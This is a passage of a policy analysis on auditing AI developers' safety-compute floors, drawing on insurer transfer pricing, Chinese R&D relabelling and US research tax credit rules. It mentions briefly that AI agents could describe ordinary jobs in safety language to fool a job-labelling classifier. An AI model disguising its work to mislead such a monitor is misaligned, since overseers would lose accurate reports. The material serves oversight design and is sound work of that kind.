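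A follow-up, Brookings' *Medicare Advantage spending, medical loss ratios, and related businesses*, compared plans from 2016 to 2019. Plans whose share of spending on related businesses was 10 percentage points higher spent about 1.4% more per member, enough to raise their care ratio by 1.3 points. This is weak evidence, because plans that own clinics may differ from other plans in ways the analysis couldn't measure. Plans that relied heavily on related businesses also generally had lower care ratios than other plans.

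The best evidence comes from Kakani, Yde and colleagues (2026), in *Profit Regulation and Strategic Transfer Pricing by Vertically Integrated Firms*. They studied seven insurers that owned pharmacies, using Medicare drug claims from 2010 to 2016. After the 85% minimum took effect in 2014, prices for the same drug under the same plan rose by 9.5% at the insurers' own pharmacies relative to other pharmacies. The relative rise was 17.8% for plans with a care ratio below 90%, which were most at risk of missing the minimum, and 2.9% for the rest.

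The rule probably caused the increase. Prices at the two groups of pharmacies had moved together until 2013, when the government published the rule's details, and the increase was largest where the rule put the most pressure on insurers. Kakani and colleagues estimate that the rule added $1.2 billion to drug spending over three years. Outsiders, mainly Medicare, paid about a quarter of that. The $1.2 billion was only about 2% of the insurers' spending at their own pharmacies, perhaps because only a quarter of plans had ratios below 90%. A safety floor well above what developers do today would put pressure on nearly all of them.

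Arnold and Fulton (2025), in *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers*, studied doctors instead of pharmacies. UnitedHealth Group owns both UnitedHealthcare, the largest private US insurer, and Optum, which oversees more than 90,000 doctors. Healthcare Dive reports that in 2024 UnitedHealthcare paid 62% more than rival insurers to Optum practices and 38% more to other practices. Since 1.62 / 1.38 is about 1.17, it paid Optum about 17% more after adjusting for the higher prices it generally paid. The gap was 61% in markets where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of the business.

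UnitedHealth called the study "flat-out wrong" and said it pays Optum about what it pays other practices. It accused the researchers of picking favorable data and their funders of bias, and argued that an insurer overpaying by 17% couldn't offer competitive plans. That last argument is less convincing in markets with few competitors, where the gap was largest, but the complaint about the data is stronger. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study suggests UnitedHealthcare pays Optum docs more than other providers*, only 705 of more than 385,000 observations involved UnitedHealthcare paying Optum, and the study covered just 14 billing codes. The study also has no comparison from before the rule, so it can't show that the rule caused the gap. Brown University School of Public Health's *UnitedHealthcare pays more to its own physician practices than others, study finds* (2025) reports that the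 researchers don't accuse the company of breaking any law.

Common ownership can also have benefits. UnitedHealth Group (2026) argues that it aligns the interests of patients, doctors and insurers, whereas a hospital that owns a doctors' practice profits from admitting more patients. An AI developer could similarly argue that a specialized affiliate does better safety research. A rule can allow for that by counting the affiliate's work at cost.

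The insurance evidence applies mainly to floors on spending, because insurers raised prices, which wouldn't help a developer whose floor counts chip-hours. Researchers could detect the increases by comparing prices with those insurers paid unrelated pharmacies for the same drugs. No two safety projects are the same, so overpayment for them would be harder to detect. Medicare and patients pay part of the bill when an insurer raises its pharmacy prices, and they may object, while no outsider pays when an AI developer overpays its own affiliate. Insurers' behavior is good evidence that groups exploit internal prices when a ratio rewards it, but it can't show how large the effect would be for AI developers.

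The proposed remedies are easier to transfer. Brookings' *Related businesses and preservation of Medicare's Medical Loss Ratio rules* proposes first requiring insurers to identify their related businesses and report the prices they pay them. The regulator would then compare those prices with arm's-length prices, which are what unrelated companies would charge. Where no such price exists, the company and the regulator would agree on a method in advance. For an AI developer, chip rental has a market price, although rents can vary a lot between contracts signed a few months apart. Safety research has no market price, so the rule should count only the affiliate's actual costs, excluding profit.

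### Joint ventures, licenses and research from outside firms

Suppose two developers each own and fund half of a venture that uses 200 units of compute for experiments and gives both of them the results. Neither developer would count any of those units under a strict majority-control test, and both would count all 200 under a benefit test. Splitting the units in proportion to what each developer pays gives them 100 each, so every unit is counted once. But a developer could then pay a tenth of the cost, receive all the results and count only 20 units. The rule could prevent this by splitting the compute according to rights to the results whenever those rights differ from the cost shares.

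The New York law lists joint ventures among the persons it covers, so a venture that trained a frontier model could itself be a developer. In that case, the rule should count the venture's compute only once, toward either the venture or its owners.

Some partnerships are harder to classify. Epoch AI describes a 2026 deal in which SpaceX's AI business and Cursor, which makes coding software, share Colossus compute to develop models together. SpaceX also received an option to buy Cursor. Epoch AI considers the deal something between a cloud contract and an acquisition. Under a control test, Cursor's share of the work would probably stay outside SpaceX's base until SpaceX exercised the option. The benefit test would include it from the start if SpaceX had rights to the models.

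When a company licenses a finished model, the training compute should usually stay in the base of the company that trained it. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and has been non-exclusive since April. If Microsoft uses those models to develop its own, that further work belongs in Microsoft's base, but adding OpenAI's original training would count that training twice. The exception is a license arranged before training begins. If the example developer paid an outside company to train a model and then took an exclusive license to it, the training would belong in the developer's base because the developer ordered it.

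The same test should apply to research from outside firms, including firms that pose as customers. Under the California and New York laws, giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. A floor could likewise count that third party's compute as the developer's research, regardless of the contract's wording. A dataset the firm sells to any buyer would stay outside the developer's base.

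The developer may not know how much compute an outside firm used. A drafter could require contracts to include the figure and, when it is missing, require the developer to convert the whole price into chip-hours at a standard rate. If a firm charged $9 million for a study and the standard rate was $3 an hour, the developer would have to count 3 million chip-hours. If two thirds of the price was for salaries, the firm could show this from its records and reduce the figure to 1 million. The developer would therefore have good reason to hire firms that keep such records.

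Safety research that a developer buys should count both as safety work and as part of the base. If an outside group did 20 units of safety research for the example developer, the developer's safety share would rise from 5% to 50/620, or 8.1%. Counting those units as safety work but leaving them out of the base would give 50/600, or 8.3%. The difference is small for one contract, but it grows as a developer buys more of its safety research.

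## Checking the reported figure

A reported safety share can be wrong because the developer left out chips, misstated how long they ran or put jobs in the wrong category. Records of chips and running time usually exist because suppliers bill for them. Records of each job's purpose are much less detailed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates compute distribution as relatively straightforward for companies to track. Gan is less optimistic and writes that AI labs "do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need".

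### Anthropic's estimate for one week in July

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute. The estimate covers the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes, and its base leaves out customer inference. If R&D took between 60% and 73% of all Anthropic's compute that week, safety's share of the total was between 3.6% and 4.4%. Anyone comparing Anthropic with a floor on total compute should use a figure in that range, not the 6%.

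Gan describes the labels behind the estimate as best-effort, and a share this small is sensitive to labelling errors. If a third of the compute Anthropic labelled as safety was product work, the true figure was 4%. If 2% of the other R&D compute was safety work not labelled as such, the true figure was 7.9%.

A single week can also be unrepresentative. Suppose the example developer does its 80 units of final training in ten weeks of the year and spreads its experiments and safety research evenly. Safety is then 6.25% of research compute for the year, but 7.5% in a week without final training and 3.7% in a week with it. A developer that knew which week would be measured could also schedule its safety experiments for that week. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow the frontier. The estimate is a rough indication that safety's share was well below a tenth, but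 it couldn't settle whether Anthropic met a 5% floor.

### From a list of chips to a list of jobs

An audit should start with the chips, because a developer can leave a job out of a log much more easily than it can hide a data center. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute suits regulation partly because outsiders can detect and count it. One option they discuss is an international registry of AI chips, which would give an auditor a list the developer didn't write. They disagree among themselves about which options are desirable.

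Suppose one unit of the example developer's compute is ten reference-type chips running for a year.

| Step | Main records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List every chip the developer owns or rents | Purchase orders, rental contracts, affiliates' records | 11,000 chips all year, 3,000 more from July |
| Calculate the hours available | Delivery and return dates | 1,100 + 150 = 1,250 units |
| Subtract idle time | Usage meters, power readings | 1,250 − 200 = 1,050 units |
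| Match the rest to jobs | Job logs, customer billing | 1,000 units matched, 50 unexplained |

The dates matter because a contract may begin months before the chips arrive. The auditor also has to define idle time. A chip is idle if it has no job, but not if its job is waiting for data, since nobody else could have used it. A developer could hide work by running it outside the system that logs jobs and reporting the chips as idle. Power readings would help expose this, because a busy chip draws several times as much electricity as an idle one.

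The 50 unexplained units may have an innocent cause, such as jobs that crashed before writing a final log entry, quick tests that engineers ran by hand, or a disagreement between two meters. They could also be experiments the developer didn't want to report. The next table gives the safety share under each possibility.

| What the 50 units were | Share of the 480-unit base | Share of the 600-unit base | Share of all compute |
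|---|---|---|---|
| A metering error | 6.25% | 5% | 3% |
| Customer inference | 6.25% | 5% | 2.9% |
| Experiments | 5.7% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Safety research | 15.1% | 12.3% | 7.6% |

On the 600-unit base, the developer could be below a 5% floor or comfortably above a 10% one. The gap is larger than the developer's whole safety program, although it is less than 5% of the compute the chips performed and would be respectable if the auditor only needed the total.

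If *s* is the safety work the auditor has confirmed, *B* the confirmed base and *u* the unexplained compute, the true share is between

*s* / (*B* + *u*) and (*s* + *u*) / (*B* + *u*).

The width of this range is *u* / (*B* + *u*), or 7.7 percentage points here. To narrow it to one point, the auditor would have to explain all but about 6 of the 1,050 units.

The auditor should report the lowest figure, 4.6%, until the developer finds better records, because defaulting to the highest figure would reward a developer for losing its logs. If the developer did unlogged safety research, it should be able to produce code, results or messages from the time.

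### Reading jobs and questioning staff

Matching a chip-hour to a job proves that the job ran, but not that the developer put it in the right category. To check the category, the auditor has to read some of the jobs. The best unit to select is usually a project, because a single safety experiment may consist of hundreds of jobs that are meaningless alone. Bodkin and colleagues make a similar choice in their proposal for auditing whether researchers understand their own work. Their auditors select a "contribution", defined by its purpose and effect, even if it took hundreds of simultaneous agent runs.

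Large projects deserve most of the attention. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) treat activities that use little compute as negligible, because misclassifying them hardly changes the total. Suppose ten projects account for 24 of the example developer's 30 units of safety research. The auditor reads all ten and finds that one, which used 4 units, was preference training for a product. The auditor then samples 60 jobs at random from the other 6 units, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its size, and finds that 15 are not safety research. That is a quarter of the sample, which suggests that another 1.5 units were wrongly labelled.

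Confirmed safety research falls to 24.5 units. If the 50 unexplained units count as experiments, the safety share is 24.5/650, or 3.8%. Random sampling adds little uncertainty because it covers only the small projects. The true error rate among those projects is probably between 14% and 36%, which puts the safety share between 3.7% and 3.9%.

The auditor should also sample jobs outside the safety category, especially customer inference, where a developer might hide research. If 300 randomly chosen chip-hours of customer inference all served real customers, the auditor can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of that category is misclassified. For the example developer, that is at most 4 units, which would raise a 10% floor on research and internal use by only 0.4 units. The auditor has less need to search the experiments for unclaimed safety research, since the developer has good reason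 to find it itself.

The auditor can then check what they have read by interviewing staff. In an invented example by Bodkin and colleagues, a team leader says that an automated system ignores experiments that end early. When the auditor asks to see the code, the team finds that the system gives those experiments a partial score. The team found the error because the auditor asked a follow-up question and the staff had to answer without AI help. In a compute audit, a researcher might say that a training run tested whether a model hides its reasoning. The auditor could ask who requested the run, what the team would have done with a different result, and where the trained model went. If a product team received the model, the run probably wasn't only safety research.

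Asking staff what share of their work counts as safety is less useful. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Questions about a particular job avoid much of this problem because the auditor can check the answers against the log.

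### Labelling jobs as they start

Auditing is much easier if the developer labels each job before it runs. The software that assigns jobs to chips can block a job until a researcher enters its project and purpose, and it can record every later change to the label. A label from the day of the job is better evidence than one from the week before the annual report, when the developer knows how much more safety work it needs to meet the floor.

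Dean and Larsen propose a database of all of a company's compute, recording the chip-hours and other details of every workload. In their example, an R&D entry lists who ran the job and the chip type, model, code and dataset used. The company would adjust for differences between chips, separate capability work from other work, and disclose the totals for auditors to check. Much of this information is hard to fake consistently, because the code and data have to fit the claimed purpose.

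Dean and Larsen argue that this basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under great pressure to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. In their example disclosures, capability R&D takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one, and an auditor could easily tell those apart. A safety floor needs more precision, because if the error were 6% of all compute, it would be 60 units for the example developer, twice its safety research.

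Developers will probably use AI models to label jobs, since there are too many for people to read. A small error rate can have a large effect on the reported percentage, because most jobs are not safety research. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of the example developer's 30 units of safety research, but also labels 5% of the other 570 units as safety. The reported total would be 27 + 28.5 = 55.5 units, which is 9.3% of the base instead of 5%.

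An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them. If *d* is the fraction of safety research that the classifier recognizes and *e* the fraction of other work that it wrongly accepts, then

true share = (reported share − *e*) / (*d* − *e*).

Here that gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5%. The auditor has to estimate the error rates by reading a sample of jobs. It has to do this regularly, because a developer that learned what the classifier looked for could have its agents describe ordinary jobs in the language of safety research.

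Westover and Sheffield recommend resolving doubtful cases against the developer. Their classification is meant to limit capability work, and they consider it much worse to miss such work than to count some harmless work by mistake. They want reasonable experts to agree on most cases, and suggest that if this proves too difficult, regulators could drop the exemption for narrow safety activities. Regulators enforcing a floor would still have to identify safety research, because it is the numerator. But the same caution is sensible for a floor, so a job with two plausible purposes should not count as safety research by default.

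### What outsiders can see

Cloud providers can confirm how many chips they supplied and for how long, so they are the best outside check on the early steps of an audit. They can often also tell training from inference, according to research that Gan cites. Training typically uses many connected chips for a long time, while inference handles a stream of separate requests. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it includes so much inference.

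Telling safety research from capability research is harder. One researcher may fine-tune a model to see whether it learns to deceive its users, while another fine-tunes the same model to write better code. Both jobs can use the same software on the same chips, and the cloud provider may not see the data or know the purpose of either job. Some safety research also advances capability, so even someone who knew everything about a job couldn't always tell how to count it.

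Monitoring by cloud providers has drawbacks too. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute reporting could expose commercial secrets and threaten personal privacy. They discuss ways for a regulator to learn about a workload without seeing everything in it. These methods would be most useful for checking totals and broad categories, since identifying an experiment's purpose often requires the details they are meant to protect.

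Outsiders without access to any records can check only the largest quantities. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The upper figure is 50% higher than the lower one. Outsiders could use an estimate this imprecise to detect that a developer had left a major data center out of its inventory, but not to check 50 unexplained units.

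Published research gives some evidence that safety work took place. In *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke compared the output of three companies. Finke considers the analysis's biggest fault to be that it treats all publications equally, regardless of effort, and suggests weighting them by number of authors or another measure of effort. Even a weighted count might be a poor measure of compute, since a paper with twenty authors may need fewer chips than one with two.

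A better use of publications is to check individual claims. Suppose the example developer reports 10 units of compute for a safety project, and an auditor calculates from the published paper that its experiments needed 2. The other 8 units could have gone to failed runs and early tests, which papers usually leave out, but the developer should have logs of them. Publication is more informative if the rule requires developers to release all code and results, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

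Employees may know things that aren't in logs or papers. A safety researcher knows whether the team received its chips, and an engineer knows whether a manager asked to relabel an old project. Fortune's sources on OpenAI's Superalignment team could report a shortage of compute even though nobody had defined the 20%. They feared for their jobs or equity, so whistleblower protections should cover stock as well as employment. A tip can't establish a percentage, but it can direct the auditor to the right compute jobs.

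### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By late 2026 both companies had given outside organizations closer access, though not to audit a safety floor. Anthropic said in its September publication that it planned to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor, among other things, "key metrics such as the ones in this piece". Those metrics include compute allocation, so the plan covers it at least in outline.

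In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto a report.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research is an example of such access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on training compute, headcount, benchmarks and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

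METR estimated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and Chan and Huamani report that the analysis relied on internal data from the company. That data included some of the records needed for a floor. Relying on company data was reasonable for METR's purpose, but to verify a floor, an auditor would also need records from chip suppliers and cloud providers. Without them, the auditor might not detect compute that the company had left out.

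The access did let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Redaction limits what the public can learn from such work. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to reveal whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The same arrangement would suit a compute audit. The developer could redact its chip counts and project names, while the auditor published the safety share, the unexplained share and the definition of the base.

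OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An assessor could check OpenAI's compute accounts only if its agreed scope included them. These organizations mainly test models or study how they work, so a regulator that wanted a compute audit would probably need to add people with experience of accounting and data centers.

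Existing standards for AI assessment don't guarantee the access a compute audit needs either. Bodkin and colleagues describe AEF-1, a voluntary checklist for outside evaluators, which covers access to AI systems, data and documentation but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the staff. They also describe a 2026 proposal for four levels of assurance. The upper three call for engagements lasting at least months and the authority to interview staff. A compute audit requires that authority and access to the job logs.

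### Warning signs from Chinese tax records

An auditor could check whether firms' reported figures cluster just above the required percentage, using the method Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu used to study China's R&D tax cut. Without a tax cut, the number of firms reporting each ratio of R&D to sales should change smoothly as the ratio rises, so a cluster just above a threshold for the cut shows that firms were responding to it.

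A cluster just above the threshold doesn't prove that firms cheated, because an honest firm that increased its R&D only to qualify would also stop there. The drop in other administrative expenses at the same thresholds was stronger evidence of relabelling.

The study estimated that 24.2% of reported Chinese R&D was relabelled. If the same were true of an AI developer's reported safety research, a reported 60 units would contain about 45.5 units of real work, and the actual share behind a reported 10% would be 7.6%. There is no particular reason to expect the same fraction for AI developers. A safety floor might apply to only a handful of them, so an auditor couldn't compare thousands of firms as a tax authority can, and would have to look for similar patterns in one company's records over time.

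| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The safety share stays just above the floor while the base changes a lot | The developer does only as much safety work as it must | Whether it changed labels shortly before reporting |
| Safety compute rises as evaluations or preference training fall by the same amount | Staff and chips really moved to safety | Whether the same people ran the same code before and after |
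| Safety compute doubles, but the team and its projects stay the same | Experiments became larger | Compute per experiment |
| Product teams use most of the results | The research had two uses | Who requested the work, and why |

The second sign is the closest equivalent to the fall in Chinese firms' administrative expenses. Suppose the example developer's safety research rises from 30 units to 60 while its evaluations and preference training fall from 70 units to 40. Its totals would be the same whether it moved 30 units to new safety projects or only relabeled them. The economists studying China couldn't fully separate these possibilities either, but someone auditing an AI developer can do better by checking the job logs, which record what ran on the chips before and after the change.

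These comparisons work only if the auditor has records from before the floor took effect. A developer that expects a rule could start relabelling a year early to make its first audited year look normal. The job logs should therefore go back at least to when lawmakers proposed the floor, and the auditor should check whether the developer has changed its definition of safety research since then.

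## Writing rules that make moving spending unprofitable

Audits deter a developer from disguising work only if the expected penalty exceeds what the disguise saves. Suppose auditors catch a fraction *p* of disguised work and make the developer do *k* times the safety research it avoided. Disguising work then loses money on average only if *k* is more than 1/*p*. If auditors catch a quarter of it, the developer must owe more than four times the research it avoided. Drafters can also write rules that reduce the saving, so that a developer gains little even when auditors miss the disguised work.

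US tax law has had a similar problem since 1981, when Congress created the research tax credit to encourage companies to do more research. The credit also gave them a reason to call more of their work research. The current statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, sets the standard credit at 20% of a company's research expenses above a base amount. For most companies, that amount depends on their past ratio of research to sales. A company can instead claim 14% of its research expenses above half its average research expenses for the previous three years.

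A company claiming the credit has a reason to overstate all its research. Under a safety floor, it has a reason to overstate its safety research and understate the rest. The credit's limits on what companies can claim therefore work for safety research, but a drafter has to reverse some of them when defining the base.

### Five protective clauses

A drafter should start with a rule that unlabelled compute counts in the base and never as safety research. Without this rule, a developer could shrink its base by losing its logs. Under a 10% floor on research compute, a developer that leaves a unit of safety research unlabelled loses a full unit of credit, and one that leaves a unit of customer inference unlabelled adds 0.1 units to its requirement. Leaving a non-safety experiment unlabelled changes nothing, because it would count in the base anyway. The rule also penalizes honest mistakes, such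 as crashed logging software, and a developer can get around it by attaching a false label.

The research credit also puts the burden of proof on the company. KPMG notes that the law lets companies keep records in any form, as long as they are detailed enough to show that the expenses qualify. In February 2026, the US Tax Court accepted some of a poultry producer's trials of vaccines, probiotics and genetic lines as research but rejected others for lack of evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Tax Court Memorandum Decision Awards Limited Research Tax Credits* (2026).

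The next clause assigns each job to one category based on its main use. This stops a developer from claiming that a fifth of every training run is safety research. But if "main use" means more than half, a developer can add other work to its safety jobs and count it all as safety. The example developer could add almost 30 units of product work to its 30 units of safety research and report nearly 60 units, the whole requirement under a 10% floor on its 600-unit base. If safety had to make up four fifths of a job, the developer could add only 7.5 units. A high threshold may exclude a job with some real safety value, although the developer can avoid this by running the safety part as a separate job.

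Tax law uses a similar threshold for staff. If substantially all of an employee's work is research, all of it counts, according to the statute in GovInfo's *Credit for increasing research activities*. For software that serves both office administration and customers, a company can claim the customer-facing part if it can identify that part separately, and under certain conditions 25% of the rest, without passing the stricter test for internal software.

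Categories should also stay fixed from year to year, and a developer that changes one should restate its earlier figures. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) require this for the research credit. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on research and then relabels another $20 million of ordinary costs as research. Under the 14% method, its credit rises from $7 million to $9.8 million if it leaves the earlier years alone, but only to $8.4 million, half the gain, if it has to add the same kind of costs to those years.

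Restating past figures is less effective with a floor, because a floor requires a level, not an increase. If the example developer reclassifies 30 units of evaluations as safety research, its share rises from 5% to 10% of the 600-unit base. Readers could see from a restated figure for the previous year that nothing had changed, but the developer would still meet the floor. The clause should therefore keep the old categories in force until the regulator approves new ones, though this may delay credit for new kinds of safety research. A developer can also keep the same categories and gradually change what its staff put in them.

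Restating past figures can require very old records. Under the standard method, an established company's past ratio of research to sales comes from 1984 to 1988. IRS's *The consistency requirement* (2005) explains that the company must use consistent definitions for those years even if it is too late to amend its returns. KPMG (2026) reports that the court in the poultry case rejected estimates for earlier years because they lacked a sufficient factual basis. The producer therefore received a credit of 6% of its accepted expenses. With good records, a company whose spending had just doubled from a steady level could get 10.5%. For a floor, three years of restated figures would probably be enough to reveal a change without requiring such old records.

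The fourth clause requires the developer's figures to agree with those it gives tax authorities and investors. It targets a developer that calls a project research on its tax return and customer inference in its safety report. Suppose a unit of compute costs $1 million and qualifies for the research tax credit. Under a 10% floor, moving the unit out of the base reduces the developer's required spending on safety research by $100,000. If the developer must also remove the unit from its tax return, it loses $140,000 of credit that year but regains $70,000 over the next three years, because the removal lowers the average used to calculate its later credits. The clause therefore reduces the developer's gain from $100,000 to $30,000.

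The IRS already relies on a similar check for large companies. It accepts the R&D figure in a company's audited accounts, after set adjustments, as sufficient evidence of research expenses. It reasons that falsifying the figure could amount to fraud and put the company in default on its loans. The arrangement excludes contract costs because someone has to read each contract to see who funded the work.

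The figures will rarely match exactly. For example, R&D in audited accounts generally leaves out software built to provide an online service, which could include part of a chatbot's development. The clause should therefore require a table explaining each difference. The table takes time to prepare, and a developer can still get around the clause by choosing the same convenient classification for all three audiences from the start.

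Last, the developer should report reorganizations. If the example developer sold a group that ran 200 units of experiments, its base would fall from 600 units to 400 and its requirement from 60 to 40, even if it kept buying the group's results. Under the research credit, a company that sells a research unit removes the unit's past expenses from its history, but some or all of them go back in if the company pays the buyer for research within the next three years. A floor could keep the 200 units in the base for as long as the developer buys the group's work. This clause would add paperwork to ordinary reorganizations, and it would miss a group whose staff resign and start their own firm. Counting all research that the developer orders from outside would cover that case.

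### Related companies, contracts and rented computers

The research credit treats companies under more than 50% common ownership as a single taxpayer. They calculate one credit for the group and divide it according to each company's research expenses. CustomsMobile's *Aggregation of expenditures* reproduces the regulation, which generally ignores payments within the group. If one company does research for another, only the company doing the research counts its costs. If a company rents equipment from outside the group and passes it on to an affiliate at a markup, only the rent paid to the outside owner counts. A business can belong to only one group in a year.

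These rules would stop the developer from meeting a spending floor by overpaying an affiliate for safety research, because only the affiliate's own costs would count. The group rule would not cover an affiliate in which the developer kept a 49% stake, so a floor also needs the test based on who orders the work.

The credit counts only 65% of what a company pays outsiders for most research. A drafter could apply the same discount to purchased safety research in a floor on spending, to make overpaying less worthwhile. Purchased capability research should count in full in the base, because a discount there would reward outsourcing. If the example developer ordered 100 units of its experiments from another firm and counted only 65, its requirement under a 10% floor would fall by 3.5 units.

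A company also can't claim research to the extent that someone else funds it, and who funded a project is still often disputed. Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Court Denies Taxpayers' Regulatory Challenge* describes a 2026 case in which the IRS accepted that an architecture firm's 48 projects involved research but argued that clients had funded them. Under the regulation, the answer depends on whether payment was conditional on the research succeeding and whether the firm kept substantial rights to the results. The court examined six projects. Payment didn't depend on success in any of them, but the firm had kept substantial rights in four, so it could claim expenses on those beyond what clients had paid. It lacked substantial rights in the other two because it needed the client's written consent to use the research again.

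The court upheld the regulation, but the law firm expects more litigation. The dispute concerned tax years 2008 to 2010, and a safety floor would be useless if it took 16 years to apply. A drafter should assign research to the company that orders it, unless the contract clearly gives the results to someone else. This rule is cruder than the tax test, but an auditor can apply it within a reporting year.

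Rented computers are the least settled part of the credit. The statute covers payments for the right to use computers in research, except to the extent that the company or its group is paid for the use of substantially identical equipment. This stops a company from claiming the rent on its computers while renting similar ones to others. Regulations from 1989 also require that someone else own and operate the computer, that it be off the company's premises, and that the company not be its primary user.

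The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* explains that neither the statute nor the regulations have been updated for cloud computing. The regulations date from when companies shared large mainframes, and they don't define "computer" or "primary". If "primary" means more than half, a company might have to ask its cloud provider how much of each server it used. The gap is real, though the article was written by KPMG advisers, whose clients would benefit from a broader rule.

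An AI developer that rents a whole data center, as Anthropic does from SpaceX, is presumably its primary user, so the rent may not qualify for the credit. A developer that uses a small part of a shared cloud has a better claim to the credit, even if it runs identical experiments. The credit also excludes the purchase price of chips and other equipment that loses value over several years. Tax returns may therefore leave out much of a developer's research compute, which weakens the fourth clause where it matters most for a floor. A floor should count the chip-hours a developer uses, whoever owns the chips and wherever they are, and lawmakers should review the definition every few years.

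### Requiring two floors at once

A double test requires the developer to meet one floor set as a percentage of research compute and a lower one set as a percentage of all compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends combining metrics because each can make up for weaknesses in the others. The same reasoning applies here, since a developer can easily shrink the research base by relabeling compute, and the total base grows with harmless customer service.

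Suppose one floor is 10% of the example developer's 600 units of research and internal use, and another is 5% of its 1,000 units of all compute. The first requires 60 units of safety research and the second requires 50, so the first binds. It binds whenever research and internal use are more than half of all compute, because 5% is half of 10%.

If the developer records 100 units of research as customer inference, the research floor falls from 60 units to 50. The total floor also requires 50, so moving more research would not lower the requirement further. The developer still has only 30 of the 50 units it needs. Under the research floor alone, it could have complied by moving 300 units.

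Moving work out of the company lowers both requirements. After 200 units of research have left, both requirements are 40 units. To comply with its existing 30 units of safety research, the developer would have to move out 400 units, at least 300 of them research. The double test therefore helps less against moving work to affiliates than against false labels. But it does nothing to stop a developer from relabelling other work as safety research, since each relabelled unit counts toward both floors.

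The second percentage involves a trade-off, which the next table shows with the research floor at 10%.

| Floor on all compute | Research the developer can call customer inference before this floor takes over | Most it can save this way | Customer inference at which this floor takes over without any disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 30 | 1,400 |
| 4% | 200 | 20 | 900 |
| 5% | 100 | 10 | 600 |

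With the second floor at 5%, the developer can increase its customer inference from 400 units to 600 without owing more safety research. At 3%, it can increase customer inference to 1,400 units, but the second floor then gives no protection until the developer has disguised half its research base as customer inference. A higher percentage suits a regulator that can't easily check which jobs served customers.

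The total must also include customer inference that cloud partners run. Otherwise the developer could move its own customer inference to a partner, relabel 300 units of research as customer inference, and meet both floors with its existing 30 units of safety research.

### What each move saves

The next table shows how many units of safety research a developer saves by moving ten units of work out of the base, assuming nobody detects the move and no protective clause applies. For the staff base, it shows how many safety researchers the developer saves by moving ten people. In the last row, agents using ten units of new compute replace ten people. A negative number means the developer owes more.

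| Move | Final training runs, 10% | Research and internal use, 10% | All compute, 5% | Both compute floors | Research staff, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel as safety | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Call it customer inference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, then 0 after 100 units | 1 |
| Call it product work | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, then 0 after 100 units | 1 |
| Place it in an affiliate | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1, then 0.5 after 200 units | 1 |
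| Buy it from outside | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1, then 0.5 after 200 units | 1 |
| Replace staff with agents | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Relabelling saves 11 under the first base because the relabelled work also leaves the base. Under every base, relabelling saves at least ten times as much per unit as any other move, so the strictest clauses should apply to safety research. Replacing staff with agents lowers the requirement only if the base is staff.

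The table leaves out the cost of each move. A single contract with an affiliate may move hundreds of units cheaply, so the group rule matters more than you would think from the small numbers in the affiliate row.

### The advantage of large legal departments

Detailed rules favor companies that can afford to study them. In the poultry case, the court rejected penalties because the producer had reasonably relied on a tax consulting firm, so paying for advice protected it even where its claims failed. For tax years beginning after 2025, the IRS also requires most companies claiming the credit to list individual projects, covering at least 80% of their research expenses or the 50 largest projects. Hehle (2026), in *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study*, warns that most accounting firms rely on spreadsheets and interviews that can't easily produce this list. A small AI developer could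 spend money on compliance that it would otherwise spend on safety research.

One reply is that a floor can exempt small companies. The new tax requirement generally exempts companies with no more than $1.5 million in research expenses and no more than $50 million in average annual sales. A floor could use the $500 million revenue threshold from the California and New York laws.

The default for unlabelled compute also makes compliance simple for smaller developers, which can treat all their compute as research and label only their safety work. For a company with 50 units of compute and no customers, a 10% floor requires 5 units whether or not it sorts its jobs. The example developer would owe 100 units instead of 60 if it didn't sort its jobs, so it has good reason to keep detailed records and can afford to.

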